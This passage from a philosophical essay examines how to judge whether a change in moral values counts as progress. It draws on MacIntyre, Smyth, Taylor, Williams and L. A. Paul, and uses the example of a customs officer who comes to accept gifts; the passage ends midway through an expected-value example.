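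Sometimes the explanation comes from a rival tradition. An Aristotelian of the late seventeenth century who learned Newton's physics would have found a solution to the projectile problem and an explanation of why his own school had never solved it. Neither would have fitted the Aristotelian view that forced motion needs a mover, so they would have failed the requirement of continuity. MacIntyre holds in chapter 18 that such a person should accept that the rival tradition is better. But the explanation has to convince the Aristotelian by the standards he already holds, and it isn't enough that his rivals find it convincing. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes the resulting change of allegiance as a movement towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational leap.

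All three conditions assume that the earlier view was in trouble by its own standards, but a duellist who never worried about his religion had no crisis to resolve. This is one reason for the judge to record the problems that holders of each view admitted. If holders of the earlier view admitted none, people with the later view may still be able to explain it, but they can offer little that those holders would recognize as an answer.

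### Smyth's demand for a theory of error

Moral error is harder to explain than the error about projectiles, because most of the causes that might explain it affect people on both sides. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth, in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, argues that anyone who claims moral knowledge, and knows that very many people have believed the opposite, owes a theory of error, which must explain how those people went wrong and not just claim that they did. For example, to explain why a child thinks a straight stick is bent, we have to say that the stick is standing in water, that sticks in water look bent to human eyes, and that the child hasn't yet seen enough of them to know better.

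Explaining how we got things right isn't enough, because the people who disagree with us may have had whatever we had. It can seem enough if we assume that they lacked it. Smyth illustrates the problem with Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. Asked why anyone should trust her, she cites normal human eyesight. If 1,000 people with normal eyesight agree with her and one doesn't, her answer still works, because any reliable process produces an occasional error. But suppose she then finds 10,000 people with normal eyesight who think the stick is straight. A person with normal eyesight is now about ten times as likely to disagree with her as to agree, so good eyesight can't explain why she is right and they are wrong.

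This is explanatory symmetry, where the explanation for one side's belief applies equally to the other's. To escape it, Suzy needs a contrastive explanation, one that shows why true belief came about in her case rather than in theirs. Perhaps she looked from above the water and they looked through the glass. But if both viewing points were equally good, this difference would explain the disagreement without showing that her side was more likely to be right.

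Smyth thinks the demand arises only where disagreement is widespread, which is why people who claim to know arithmetic don't face it. A change in one person's values is an odd case because it involves only two opinions, those of the earlier and later selves. The customs officer can't point to many people who agree with him, and at thirty-five he has the same eyes and powers of reasoning he had at twenty-five. To explain why he is right now and was wrong then, he has to find something that changed and that would make his later judgement better.

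Smyth considers two ways to refuse the demand and finds the consequences of both unacceptable. We could say that people in the past used different moral concepts and so never really disagreed with us, but then we could never agree with them either, and nobody could share a moral opinion with Aristotle. Or we could say that their beliefs were true in their circumstances, but then the ancient Babylonians may have been right to drown women for adultery.

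He then asks whether any proposed theory of error explains a wide range of past mistakes, as the historical record shows them, and whether it avoids explaining our own beliefs equally well. A theory that fails the first test is empirically inadequate, and one that fails the second is symmetrical.

### Mistakes about facts

Many philosophers say that people in the past shared our basic values but were wrong about the facts. Smyth's main example is Rosalind Hursthouse, who attributes much sexist and racist belief to false beliefs about how well different groups can reason. On this account, everyone agreed that all human beings deserve the same basic rights, but some people failed to see who was human.

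Smyth thinks this gets many cases backwards. People who disagree about abortion sometimes hope to settle the matter by agreeing on what a person is, but they apply the word "person" according to their moral views, so they then disagree about who counts as one. He thinks "rational" and "human" have often worked in the same way. Enlightenment philosophers used "human" for everybody when they wrote about universal morality, but when they turned to race or sex they used it more narrowly, changing their factual belief to fit their moral one.

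Even a plainly factual belief may be an excuse. Someone might say that we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. His conclusion follows from that reason, but he probably reached it out of disgust. If we proved to him that cockroaches were harmless, he would probably still want them dead. Smyth cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose subjects kept their moral judgements after every argument they had offered for them failed.

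Smyth also argues that people began to look for detailed psychological reasons to despise other groups only in the eighteenth century, so such reasons can't explain older hatreds. The historian John Tolan traces medieval Christian hostility to Islam largely to envy and resentment, based on fairly accurate beliefs about how successful Muslims were. Smyth concludes that factual mistakes explain some moral error, but probably not much.

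The judge can therefore ask again, as in the previous step of the test, whether the people concerned would have kept their moral view after learning the truth. If they would have, the false belief didn't cause the error.

### Class, self-interest and religion

Other philosophers blame forces that distort moral judgement. Richard Boyd cites class interest, as when medieval elites promoted doctrines that benefited them most, such as the divine right of kings. David Brink cites self-interest, which leads people to misjudge how benefits and burdens should be distributed, and argues that organized religion held back moral inquiry. Smyth agrees that these forces explain much of past belief, so the explanations pass his test of empirical adequacy.

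He thinks they fail on symmetry, since the same forces have shaped our beliefs. The story of Eve's sin strengthened misogyny, but modern belief in equality also grew out of the religious idea that all souls are equal before God. That idea helped form the culture in which people who no longer believe in God still live. Judith Shklar describes liberalism as the response of the lower and middle classes to the terror of authoritarian rulers. If she is even partly right, self-interest and class helped produce liberal belief too. Neither Boyd nor Brink gives evidence that these forces weakened during the Enlightenment.

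Smyth adds a difficulty for philosophers like Boyd and Brink, who think moral beliefs are true when they match the norms that best promote human welfare. Religion and social hierarchy exist in almost every known society, and the usual explanation is that they hold societies together and give people benefits they couldn't otherwise get. On these philosophers' theory, it is strange that religion should push people away from the truth.

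A defender of these explanations can reply that "self-interest" and "religion" are too broad to compare. Self-interest may be at work on both sides and still explain much more on one of them. It easily explains why a man believes in a privilege he enjoys, but not so well why another man comes to reject the same privilege and gives it up for nothing in return. Shklar's account fits those who gained from liberal institutions better than those who lost by them. A judge can investigate in each case whether enough people were in the second group. Smyth's objection still applies to anyone who names a distorting force without showing that it explains more on one side.

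### Failures of reasoning

Philosophers who think we learn moral truths by reasoning tend to say people in the past reasoned badly. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe one kind of good reasoning, in which someone judges two cases differently, sees that they differ only in ways that don't matter morally, and changes one of the judgements. In Peter Singer's example, we would save a child drowning in front of us but don't help a starving child far away, although distance alone doesn't seem to matter. On this account, our ancestors were worse than we are at noticing their inconsistencies.

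Smyth replies that people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. Someone who feels a tension in treating the two children differently can decide that distance matters after all. Many past societies thought that people from nearby had a stronger claim to help, so their members could consistently ignore the distant child. Smyth sees no evidence that they were less consistent than we are, and he suspects that those who accuse them of incoherence are reading modern values into them.

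Campbell and Kumar's view has some support here. Someone who restores consistency by changing what counts as relevant has to accept the new principle wherever it applies, including to himself when he is the stranger. A traveller who thinks that distance cancels any claim to help, but demands help when robbed abroad, hasn't restored consistency. Past societies may have had answers to this, and many had rules of hospitality for such cases. But a judge can still look in the record for how holders of the earlier view reacted when others applied their principles to them.

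Intuitionists, who hold that people can know basic moral truths just by understanding them, have fewer explanations available. Smyth's example is Henry Sidgwick's principle that every person's welfare counts equally. If the principle is self-evident, people who rejected it can't have gone wrong by reasoning badly or overlooking evidence, since believing it requires neither inference nor evidence. Intuitionists have to say that these people didn't understand it, and Smyth finds it hard to believe that most people in the ancient and medieval worlds couldn't understand such a simple sentence. The intuitionist W. D. Ross said that earlier generations lacked moral maturity. But unless "maturity" means something other than having the right opinions, Ross is only repeating that they were wrong, without explaining why.

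One possible explanation for the earlier view is that people in unequal societies rarely thought about equality. Smyth doubts this, and says that it wouldn't help even if it were true, because people who believe in equality rarely think seriously about inequality, so the explanation applies to both sides.

### Smyth's conclusion, and how far it reaches

Smyth doesn't conclude that moral knowledge is impossible. He shares the modern belief in racial and sexual equality and hopes someone will find a theory of error that vindicates it. But he thinks the stories that defenders of moral knowledge now have either lack historical support or undermine their own beliefs, and that a better theory will require major changes to the philosophical frameworks many of them use. In a later paper in *Inquiry*, Smyth (2020) again complains that philosophers have neglected the social history of morality, and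 he offers a genealogy, which he describes as tentative and provisional, of what he calls emancipatory values.

His argument is a weaker objection to the asymmetry test than to a general defence of moral knowledge. He wants one theory that explains thousands of years of error, and he rejects factual mistakes because they explain only some of it. Someone applying the test only has to explain one change. Doctors can explain particular illnesses without a single theory of why people fall ill. If a factual mistake did lead one society to a false moral belief, the fact that it didn't mislead others is no objection.

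With this narrower aim, a story has to fit only one case, so it is easier to invent, and the judge loses the check of comparing it with others. She can recover some of that check by asking whether the supposed cause had similar effects elsewhere. If she says that officers thought all gifts corrupt because they were isolated from ordinary merchants, then officers at ports where the two groups mixed should have been less strict.

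We often know that someone is wrong without knowing why, so Smyth might also seem to ask for too much. An accountant whose total differs from a colleague's can confirm hers with a calculator and know that he made a mistake, even if she never finds out which figure he misread. This objection is fair where something like a calculator exists, but people have no such device in morals. And if thousands of competent accountants reached the colleague's total with their own calculators, she would have to explain their totals too.

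Smyth's symmetry test therefore matters more to the judge than Smyth's demand for a theory that covers most of history. The test separates explanations that favour one side from those that either side could use. The older officer says that his younger self was anxious to look honest to his superiors, but he is presumably anxious himself to look agreeable to his colleagues, who all take gifts. If the wish for approval discredits the younger man's opinion, it discredits the older man's too.

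### The circularity objection

Even a good theory of error seems to assume what it should prove. An explanation of why people were wrong makes sense only if they were wrong, which is what the two sides disagree about. A duellist who heard his view explained by his fear of losing friends and career could correctly reply that the explanation assumes he had no real duty to fight.

Smyth accepts this about theories of error in general. The facts about sticks and water explain the child's belief on the assumption that it is mistaken, but they don't prove that the stick is straight. They bear on how much to trust the belief, which is a separate question from whether it is true.

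The origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false either. Assuming that it does is what logicians call the genetic fallacy, and Payne gives the example of someone who argues that a president's tax policies are wrong because the president is corrupt. A person may reach a true belief through vanity or fear. Suppose a port officer reports that a crate weighs two tonnes, and we then learn that his scale has been stuck at two tonnes all week. The crate may still weigh two tonnes, but the reading is no evidence either way, because he would have got it whatever was in the crate.

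The older officer can undermine his younger self's conviction that gifts are wrong by describing the anxiety behind it. If the young man would have thought gifts wrong whether or not they were, his conviction gives us no reason to think them wrong. The younger man's account of the older one undermines the older man's conviction in the same way, so the judge still doesn't know whether gifts are wrong.

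The case against the earlier view needs some reason to think it mistaken besides the story about its causes. The physicists had such reasons, since Aristotelians themselves acknowledged that the thrown stone was a problem, and the new theory predicted paths that anyone could check. Explaining the old theory's appeal added to the case only after that, because it showed how so many able people could have missed the truth.

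In morals, the best place to find such a reason is among the things that holders of the earlier view already accept. Payne defends a kind of *ad hominem* argument that, unlike the usual insult, starts from an opponent's own commitments and tries to show that they conflict. He quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's warning that such an argument shows only that this particular person can't consistently hold his view. It doesn't show which of his beliefs he should give up. The Christian duellist, for example, could have kept the duel and given up the commandment. This problem is close to Smyth's complaint about consistency.

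The argument is therefore not circular, but it is weaker in morals than in physics. A defender of the later view starts with a problem that holders of the earlier view admit, proposes a solution, and then explains why they hadn't found it. Each step can fail, and the other steps wouldn't hide the failure. If holders of the earlier view never felt the problem, or could have solved it just as well without changing their values, explaining their motives can't make up for that.

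### A checklist for a theory of error

A judge can use these questions to assess an account of the earlier error. The table gives the answers for two such accounts. One is the explanation physicists can give of the belief that motion needs a mover, and the other is the older customs officer's explanation of why he refused gifts when he was younger.

| Question | Motion needs a mover | The officer who refused gifts |
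|---|---|---|
| Is there a reason to think the view mistaken that its own holders could accept? | Yes. Aristotelians admitted that thrown stones were a problem | Hardly. He couldn't say whether a cup of coffee counted, but this shows only that his rule was vague |
| Does the account show why a sensible person believed it? | Yes. Friction stops almost everything that moves on the ground | Partly. He knew the rulebook and had seen little of the port |
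| Does it name a cause, or only repeat that the view was wrong? | It names one. People didn't count friction as a force | "Naive" repeats the verdict. "He had never seen a gift fail to buy a decision" names a cause |
| Would people have changed their minds if the cause had been absent? | Probably. The old rule looks much less convincing where there is little friction | Perhaps not. He might still have refused, to protect importers' trust |
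| Is the later view free of the same cause? | Yes. Physicists now include friction in their calculations | No. The wish for approval affects him at both ages |
| Is there evidence for the cause apart from the need to explain the error? | Yes. Anyone can measure friction and air resistance | Only his own memory, and he has a motive to remember it this way |
| Does the account cover what the earlier view got right? | Yes. Buridan's impetus is close to momentum | No. He has nothing to say about importers who now wonder whether they must pay |

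The older officer could improve his account. If the port's records showed that importers who never sent a bottle had waited no longer than the rest, he would have evidence his younger self might have accepted. That evidence wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the young man's motives.

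## Asking whether the earlier view can explain the change

Even if the port's records showed that gifts never shortened anyone's wait, the customs officer's younger self might still have an answer to the older man. In the third step of the test, the judge looks for the best explanation that someone with the earlier values could give for why others abandoned them. A change counts as progress only if that explanation fails, so a judge who doesn't look hard for one will count almost any change as progress.

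### An old claim about good and bad people

Plato gives a reason to expect the account to fail. In the *Republic* (409d–e), Socrates argues that good people can come to understand bad ones, but not the other way round. The best judge, he says, is an old man who learned late what injustice is, by studying it in other people. A clever, suspicious man who has done many wrongs seems formidable among people like himself, because he knows from his own case what to look for. Among good people he seems stupid, because he distrusts them without cause, since nothing in his own character shows him what honesty is like.

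C. S. Lewis makes a similar claim in *Mere Christianity* (1952). He says that people see the evil left in them more clearly as they get better and less clearly as they get worse. He compares this to how we understand sleep when we are awake and drunkenness when we are sober. He also says that someone who gives in to a temptation after five minutes doesn't know how strong it would have been an hour later.

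Descartes worried that he couldn't tell waking from dreaming. The philosopher Bernard Williams replies in his 1978 book on Descartes that although a dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming, it doesn't follow that someone awake can't tell that he is awake. People who are awake can explain dreams by the day's memories and the state of a sleeping brain, but nobody explains waking life from inside a dream. We can therefore trust waking over dreaming without a third state from which to inspect both.

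These comparisons make the claim plausible, but the moral case is harder. People who hold an earlier moral view usually defend their way of life, whereas no community of dreamers does. Plato's suspicious man explains honest people by supposing that they are hiding something or that nobody has offered them enough. Plato objects that this explanation is false, but we would already have to know something about honest people to agree with him.

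Plato and Lewis also argue in the opposite direction from the judge. They begin with someone they take to be good and say that he understands more, while the judge has to begin with who understands more and work out who is better. The judge's inference is safe only if bad people rarely understand good ones, and some do. A confidence trickster makes his living by knowing what trusting people will believe. Plato could answer that the trickster knows how honest people behave but not why honesty is worth having. But he also admits that good people can lack understanding when he says that decent young people are easy to deceive.

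### Taylor's model of moral argument

Taylor begins by contrasting two models of moral argument, without assuming who is good. In what he calls apodeictic argument, we prove our position from facts or principles that any opponent must accept, while in what he calls *ad hominem* argument, we start from what this particular opponent already accepts. His example is an argument with a Nazi. He says the Nazis never openly rejected the ban on murder, but claimed that their victims weren't really human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to everyone else. Someone arguing with a Nazi can therefore attack these excuses without having to prove that killing innocent people is wrong.

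This is relatively easy when both sides already share a principle. Taylor thinks the same kind of argument can work when they don't, if we assess the move from one view to the other instead of judging each view separately. He describes three forms of these transition arguments.

### Making sense of the other side's troubles

We usually compare theories by how well each explains the facts. Taylor, following MacIntyre, adds that people who hold one theory may also be able to explain why the other succeeded or failed. For example, physicists can explain why Aristotelians never found what pushes a thrown stone along. Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of the physicists' successes, so nobody can give an equally plausible account in which moving from their theory to the Aristotelian one is a gain.

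Like MacIntyre's conditions for ending a crisis, this argument has no force against people who admit no problem.

### Explaining the other side's success

Taylor has another argument for cases in which the earlier view had no problems by its own standards. Followers of Plato and Aristotle thought that understanding nature meant grasping a meaningful order and finding one's place in it, so they couldn't separate what the world is like from how to live. After Galileo, scientists modelled their understanding of nature on a garage mechanic's understanding of an engine, which lets him find his way around it and get things done.

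People today would probably say that modern science is better because of the technology it has produced. A thinker from before Galileo could fairly reply that he never meant control over things by "understanding", and that a civilization that damages its environment has hardly found its place in the cosmos. Each side does well by its own standards. Taylor grants that if the two had debated before either had produced any results, neither would have won.

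The results broke the tie because the older thinkers also had a theory about practical knowledge. They knew that people they called empirics found ways of producing useful effects by trial and error, but they thought this work would never amount to much. They believed that material things embodied the Forms only roughly and variably, so nobody could discover exact, universal laws by tinkering with them. Galileo's successors discovered such laws and used them with spectacular success. The older thinkers couldn't explain this, whereas modern scientists have no similar trouble explaining the older science.

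Someone might object that Taylor is judging one culture by another's standards. *Overcoming Incommensurability Through Intercultural Dialogue* (Healy, 2013) describes how the philosopher Peter Winch made this objection to people who assessed non-Western societies by the standards of scientific reasoning, which he called a category mistake. Taylor mostly avoids the mistake, because he asks the older thinkers to explain something they had said could not happen, rather than faulting them for lacking technology.

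The example also shows that the test's second condition needs revising. As first stated, it requires that someone with the earlier view cannot explain why people moved to the later one. An Aristotelian could explain why people took up the new science, since it gave them the wealth and power over nature they wanted, but he couldn't explain why it worked. Most departures from a view are easy for its holders to explain, because people are often greedy, tired or easily led. The judge should therefore also ask whether someone with the earlier view can explain what people with the later view have achieved.

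### Gruesome punishment

Taylor thinks some moral changes have the same structure. His example is the torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century, which Michel Foucault describes at the start of *Discipline and Punish*. Few parents today would openly take their children to watch one. Taylor thinks our ancestors believed that pain mattered but that other things mattered more. They saw human society as part of a meaningful cosmos and a small-scale mirror of it, and they thought a punishment had to undo the evil of the crime. For a crime as horrible as parricide, they thought the authorities had to inflict great pain in public.

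People had recognized all along that pain is bad, but their belief in that cosmic order gave them a reason to override its badness. Once they stop believing in that order, they no longer have this reason, and it becomes rational to put reducing suffering first.

This argument is weaker than the one about science, because nobody showed that gentler punishments achieved something older jurists had thought impossible. The cosmology lost its standing mainly because of changes in science, and Taylor claims that the punishments lost their justification with it. That holds only if the cosmology was the real reason for the punishments. Some people who accept modern physics still feel that an atrocious murder calls for an atrocious penalty, so the old punishments probably had other supports too. Taylor says only that his argument can perhaps justify the change, and he adds that other causes were at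 work, some possibly sinister if Foucault is right.

### Removing an error

Taylor's most unusual argument is that we sometimes know a change was a gain because we know that it removed an error, without comparing how well the two views perform. He imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant. He rubs his eyes, looks carefully, and sees that there really is one, with yellow polka dots. His first impression amounted to "maybe a pink elephant, maybe not", which was far more likely to be true than what he now believes. He still trusts the second look, because he knows that rubbing his eyes and looking carefully make him see better.

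People can change their view of themselves in the same way. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he sees that people can, he realizes that he does love her.

Taylor's moral example is Pete, who screamed at his parents, was arrogant towards his younger siblings, and constantly felt cheated of his rights. He had assumed, confusedly and mostly without realizing it, that his family owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have agreed to that principle if someone had stated it. Once he recognized the belief, he couldn't go on holding it, and he now thinks nobody should treat their family as he did. Taylor says Pete can be confident he has grown morally, because he changed by clearing up a confusion.

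Taylor admits that each of these cases concerns one person, and that the confidence may rest on a feeling rather than an argument. But a parent or social worker can turn the same move into an argument by offering Pete an interpretation of his resentment. If Pete accepts it, he has already changed. Taylor thinks this is the most common form of practical reasoning in our lives.

The argument is also easy to misuse. The older customs officer will say that he has cleared up a confusion between a present and a bribe, as Joe did between resentment and a lack of love. Joe's distinction is sound, since people often resent those they love. But the officer and his younger self disagree about whether the officer's distinction is sound. The argument therefore works only when we can identify the error without first approving of the result. We can in Pete's case, because he would have rejected the principle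 even while he was acting on it.

### A gain over one rival

Transition arguments support only the claim that one view is better than another. If a physicist proves that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, she has also ruled out the cube, the fourth power and every other rule. Someone who shows that a move from X to Y is a gain has ruled out much less, because Taylor's claim is only that Y is "less false" than X. The argument also gives no guidance to people who hold neither X nor Y. Pete was right to stop feeling cheated, but it doesn't follow that all his new ideas about what family members owe each other are correct.

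### Williams on liberalism and the old regime

Williams sets a stricter standard in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*. He calls an explanation of a change *vindicatory* if people with the later outlook can use it to make sense of their own outlook, the earlier one and the move between them, in terms that give both parties reason to recognize the move as an improvement. Moran, in *Williams, History, and 'the Impurity of Philosophy'*, explains that a vindicating history must do more than let the later tradition congratulate itself.

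This definition seems to conflict with the asymmetry test, under which holders of the earlier view can't explain the change. If an Aristotelian has reason to see Newton's physics as an improvement, he can explain that people adopted it because it was better. The conflict disappears if the test requires only that he can't explain the change as a mistake or a loss while keeping his own view. When he sees that he can't, he has a reason to think it was a gain.

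Williams thinks that the natural sciences have a vindicatory history. Scientists can typically use a later theory to explain the appearances that supported the earlier one, and can treat the earlier theory as a special or limited case, though Kuhn disputed that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's. Scientific crises are crises of explanation, and since the eighteenth century scientists have largely agreed about what counts as a crisis.

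Williams doesn't think the passage from the old regime, the hierarchical order of monarchs and nobles, to modern liberalism has such a history. Liberals have arguments for equality and against hierarchy, but the history of how liberalism came to prevail is also the history of how those forms of argument did. For liberals to have won an argument, defenders of the old regime would have had to share some aim with them, such as freedom or reason, that liberal ideas served better. Williams sees little reason to think they shared one in so radical a change, "at least until late in the process". The crises of the old order were about confidence and legitimacy. Without a vindicatory explanation, we can still call the old outlook wrong, but that means only that it fails by arguments designed to make such outlooks fail. Williams compares saying this to whistling a thin tune and wonders whether it is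 worth doing.

Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, recounts an exchange between Thomas Nagel and Williams. Nagel wrote that to reason is to think in ways that anyone looking over his shoulder ought to recognize as correct. Williams replied by imagining Louis XIV looking over the shoulder of a liberal. The king will not recognize the liberal's thoughts as correct, and anyone who says that he ought to needs a theory of error to explain why he doesn't. We have such a theory for why the ancient Greeks didn't know about electrons, since they lacked the technology to detect them. Queloz doubts that we can say anything comparable about why they had no idea of human rights.

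Taylor offers at least the start of an answer. He thinks people everywhere have some sense that human beings are especially important, but in many societies they understand it through fixed roles and beliefs about the cosmos. In some of these societies, nobody can imagine respecting each person apart from their role. Once people can imagine it, they find it hard to deny that it would be right, and its opponents have to explain what stands in the way. They say that women are human beings and would deserve equal status, *but unfortunately* the order of things forbids it, or women are less capable. Others can examine these excuses, and trying equality out has refuted some of them. Taylor claims that the opponents' position became harder and harder to defend by reason, though not that argument alone changed the position of women in the West.

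Taylor and Williams disagree less than this suggests, because both think the answer depends on how far apart the two sides are. Williams allows that defenders of the old order may have come to share some aims with liberals late in the process. Taylor contrasts nineteenth-century opponents of women's suffrage, who already accepted much of the case for it, with people for whom a family's honour can require killing a kinswoman. People judging a change will therefore often learn more from one short step than from a transformation that took centuries. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, gives the example of a move from a liberalism that supports empire to one that opposes it, which liberals on both sides presumably had reason to see as an improvement.

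However, a series of such steps may not add up to an improvement. The customs officer may have had some reason to accept each gift in turn, but his younger self would still have no reason to welcome the result. Queloz notes that Williams doesn't say whether people at the start of such a series must have reason to accept where it ends.

### When each side can explain the other

The test works only if holders of the earlier view run out of good explanations, and a relativist will doubt that they have to. MacIntyre claims that Thomism can explain its rivals' failures while they can't explain its own, and the relativist replies that the rivals can make the same claim against Thomism. A Thomist may say that modern moral philosophers never agree because they gave up the idea that human life has a purpose. A follower of Nietzsche may say that Thomists believe in a purpose because they can't bear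 life without one. Each explains the other's failure in terms that only his own side accepts.

Peña thinks MacIntyre is a relativist about rationality, though not about truth, since on MacIntyre's account people can justify a belief only from within some conceptual scheme. A person judges a rival scheme from within his own, so it is unclear how he could discover that the rival solves his problems. Peña also notes that almost all of MacIntyre's examples of a rational change of scheme come from natural science. Universities still welcome Aristotelians in ethics, but they wouldn't in biology. And when people do give up a moral or political outlook, the cause may not be a crisis in their ideas. Peña guesses that about half the staff of humanities and social science departments were Marxists of some kind before 1991. He says that few are now, and attributes the decline to political collapse.

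Srinivasan argues that science is open to the same challenge. Williams finds a vindication for Einstein's physics when he compares it with Newton's, its close ancestor, but none for liberalism when he compares it with the old regime, which is much more remote. She argues that science would also lack a vindication if we compared it with an equally remote outlook. One of her examples, taken from Wittgenstein, is a king who was brought up to believe that the world began with him and whose outlook gives him no reason to accept ours. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, written before anyone had gone to the moon, a community believes that people travel there. We explain their mistake by their belief in magic, but Srinivasan points out that they can tell "an analogous story" about what they see as our mistake.

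MacIntyre has a partial reply, because he also requires the losing side to admit a problem and, by its own standards, to find the rival's explanation convincing. In the example, neither the Thomist nor the Nietzschean offers the other such an explanation, so neither has won. But some people on each side may admit problems that the other side can explain. The case would then belong in the row of the first table where both sides can explain, and the judge would have to compare the explanations in detail.

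Srinivasan offers the believer in modern science another reply, drawn from externalism. Externalists hold that we can know something if our way of forming beliefs reliably connects us to the facts, even if we can't prove this to people who see things differently. If we were lucky enough to grow up with a reliable outlook and the believers in moon travel were not, we can know that they are wrong, even though they can tell a similar story about us. Srinivasan accepts that anyone who defends their own outlook this way reasons in a circle. Two matching stories don't prove that neither side knows the truth, but the judge still needs some other way to find out which side has been lucky.

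### Levy's objection and the appeal to human constants

Taylor relies mainly here on what he calls human constants, concerns or abilities that people share whatever their outlook. Everyone has to find their way about the world, so nobody can deny that spectacular practical success is some kind of knowledge. Everyone thinks pain is bad, even those who think other things matter more. Winch, whom critics often accuse of relativism, accepts something similar. Healy quotes him as holding that birth, death and sexual relations shape life in every known society. Gracia Calandín, in *Charles Taylor*, nonetheless sets Taylor's transition arguments against Winch and uses them to criticize moral relativism.

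Levy (2000), in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, doesn't think they succeed. He separates Taylor's appeal to the human condition from his transition argument and raises three objections:

- The appeal to the human condition may work for the example Taylor chose, but it doesn't generalize.
- All the evidence for the transition argument is compatible with a thoroughgoing relativism.
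- Even if both arguments worked, someone who went on rejecting the vindicated practice wouldn't be irrational.

The objection about generalizing is largely right, and Taylor concedes some of it. He says that human constants are much harder to establish in moral disputes, and that some cultures may be too far apart for any appeal to them. He thinks we understand almost nothing of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, for example. He also distinguishes wanting an ice cream after lunch from goals we think it would be brutish or perverse not to have, and says that a smoker who can't help wanting cigarettes hasn't shown that he ought to smoke. Similarly, a desire for revenge in every society wouldn't show that revenge is good. Taylor would accept as a constant only what our moral judgements still presuppose after we have cleared up our confusions, which is much harder to find than a common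 desire.

The objection about relativism is less damaging, because evidence can be compatible with a theory and still count against it. A relativist can say that modern science embarrassed the older thinkers only because they happened to care about practical success. But he then has to explain why people in such different societies care about it, and the obvious explanation is that they share a human nature and a world in which they have to get things done. If he accepts this, he concedes that the concern is a human constant. He can still say that a shared concern only makes the new view more likely to spread, not better. Taylor can answer this more convincingly in science than in morals, because a machine that works is evidence that its makers have learned something about the world, while a moral outlook may spread because it flatters people.

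Levy seems to be right about the remaining objection. A pre-Galilean thinker could admit that the new science gives real knowledge of how to control things, and still care more about finding his place in the cosmos. Taylor says only that people who reject a gain in practical ability can't deny that it is knowledge in some sense. The asymmetry test assesses a change, not the people who resist it, so a change can pass even if some reasonable people still regret it. Taylor himself thinks that gaining universal respect almost certainly meant losing goods that belonged to earlier ways of life.

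He may have come to care more about these losses. In later work with Hubert Dreyfus, he combined the claim that people move to more and more adequate views with pluralism about reality. Lowney sees a tension between these ideas and warns that applying pluralism too soon can bring back relativism. Someone judging a single change can accept some pluralism and still use the test, by recording the change as a gain in one respect and a loss in another.

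Human constants therefore help the judge mainly by showing which side has to give a reason, and less by deciding cases. If both sides agree that pain is bad, those who inflict it must say what outweighs it, and the judge can check whether what they say is true. The constants don't help her when both sides recognize the same two goods but rank them differently.

### Writing the earlier view's account of the loss

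The judge should find the earlier view's best account of the change by writing it out. She can imagine someone who kept the view while his friends gave it up. He would explain what they have lost, what drew them away, why they don't notice the loss, and why they do well at some things. The notes from the first step help here because they list what people with the later view can no longer say.

An eighteenth-century magistrate who saw a modern prison might explain the change as follows. A great crime damages the order in which everyone lives, and a public penalty used to repair it. Even the criminal took part, by asking pardon in a ceremony called the *amende honorable*. Later generations grew comfortable and couldn't stand the sight of pain, so they moved punishment behind walls, where they hold a man for thirty years and consider this merciful. They think of crime only as an injury to particular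 people, so they don't notice what was lost, though some victims' families still want something that a prison sentence doesn't give them.

This account gives a cause and identifies a dissatisfaction that people today would recognize. A judge who wrote only "he would say that we have gone soft" would have missed both, along with the account's weakest point, the claim about order. If crimes without a fitting penalty damage society, Europeans should have become more violent after they abandoned such executions, but they kill each other less often now than they did then. The magistrate could credit the police, but then order depends less on the penalty than he said. Or he could say that the damage is invisible, which would make his claim impossible to check.

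Pete's case is different. His earlier self might say that his parents and a social worker wore him down until he gave up a fair claim. To make this convincing, he would have to say what the claim was, and the only claim available is that a family owes more to its eldest child. He rejects that principle as soon as he hears it. If holders of the earlier view reject the best defence anyone can give of it, they can't explain the change as a loss.

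The younger customs officer does better than Pete. He can say that importers used to trust the service without having to think about it. The older man gave up that trust for presents and the good opinion of his colleagues, and he doesn't notice because importers with a grievance are unlikely to complain to him. The younger man can also accept that gifts never shortened anyone's wait, because his objection was about trust. Importers who can't see the port's records still have a reason to doubt an officer who takes gifts.

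If the port published its waiting times and importers stopped worrying, he would have to name some other harm or admit that the change was less harmful than he thought. Until then, his account stands, and the older officer's best remaining reply is that only someone who has spent ten years among the people who give these gifts can judge them.

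## When only those who changed have had the experience

The older customs officer's appeal to experience is common. Parents make it to people without children, and soldiers to civilians. If he is right, he seems to pass the asymmetry test easily, because he remembers being young and strict, while the young man can't know what it is like to be him. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on changes of this kind suggests that this advantage counts for very little.

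### The offer to become a vampire

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, in which a person gets a single chance to become one. The bite is quick and painless but irreversible. All the person's friends have already accepted, and they say that life now has a meaning it never had before and that modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens. If asked for details, they answer that "you have to be a vampire to know what it's like".

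Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something they could not have learned any other way. In a talk, she gave the example of durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia. People compare eating it to having vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, but hearing every such description still doesn't teach someone how it tastes. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what someone most cares about. Paul (2019) explains in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* that a transformative experience in the strict sense does both. Her examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating.

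Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that transformative experiences can also be unwelcome, and that many happen gradually. A decade at a port could therefore count as one, although no single day changed the officer.

### Why the usual way of choosing fails

In standard decision theory, a rational person gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a team with an even chance of winning. A win brings a profit of $105, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, and someone who maximizes expected value should take it.

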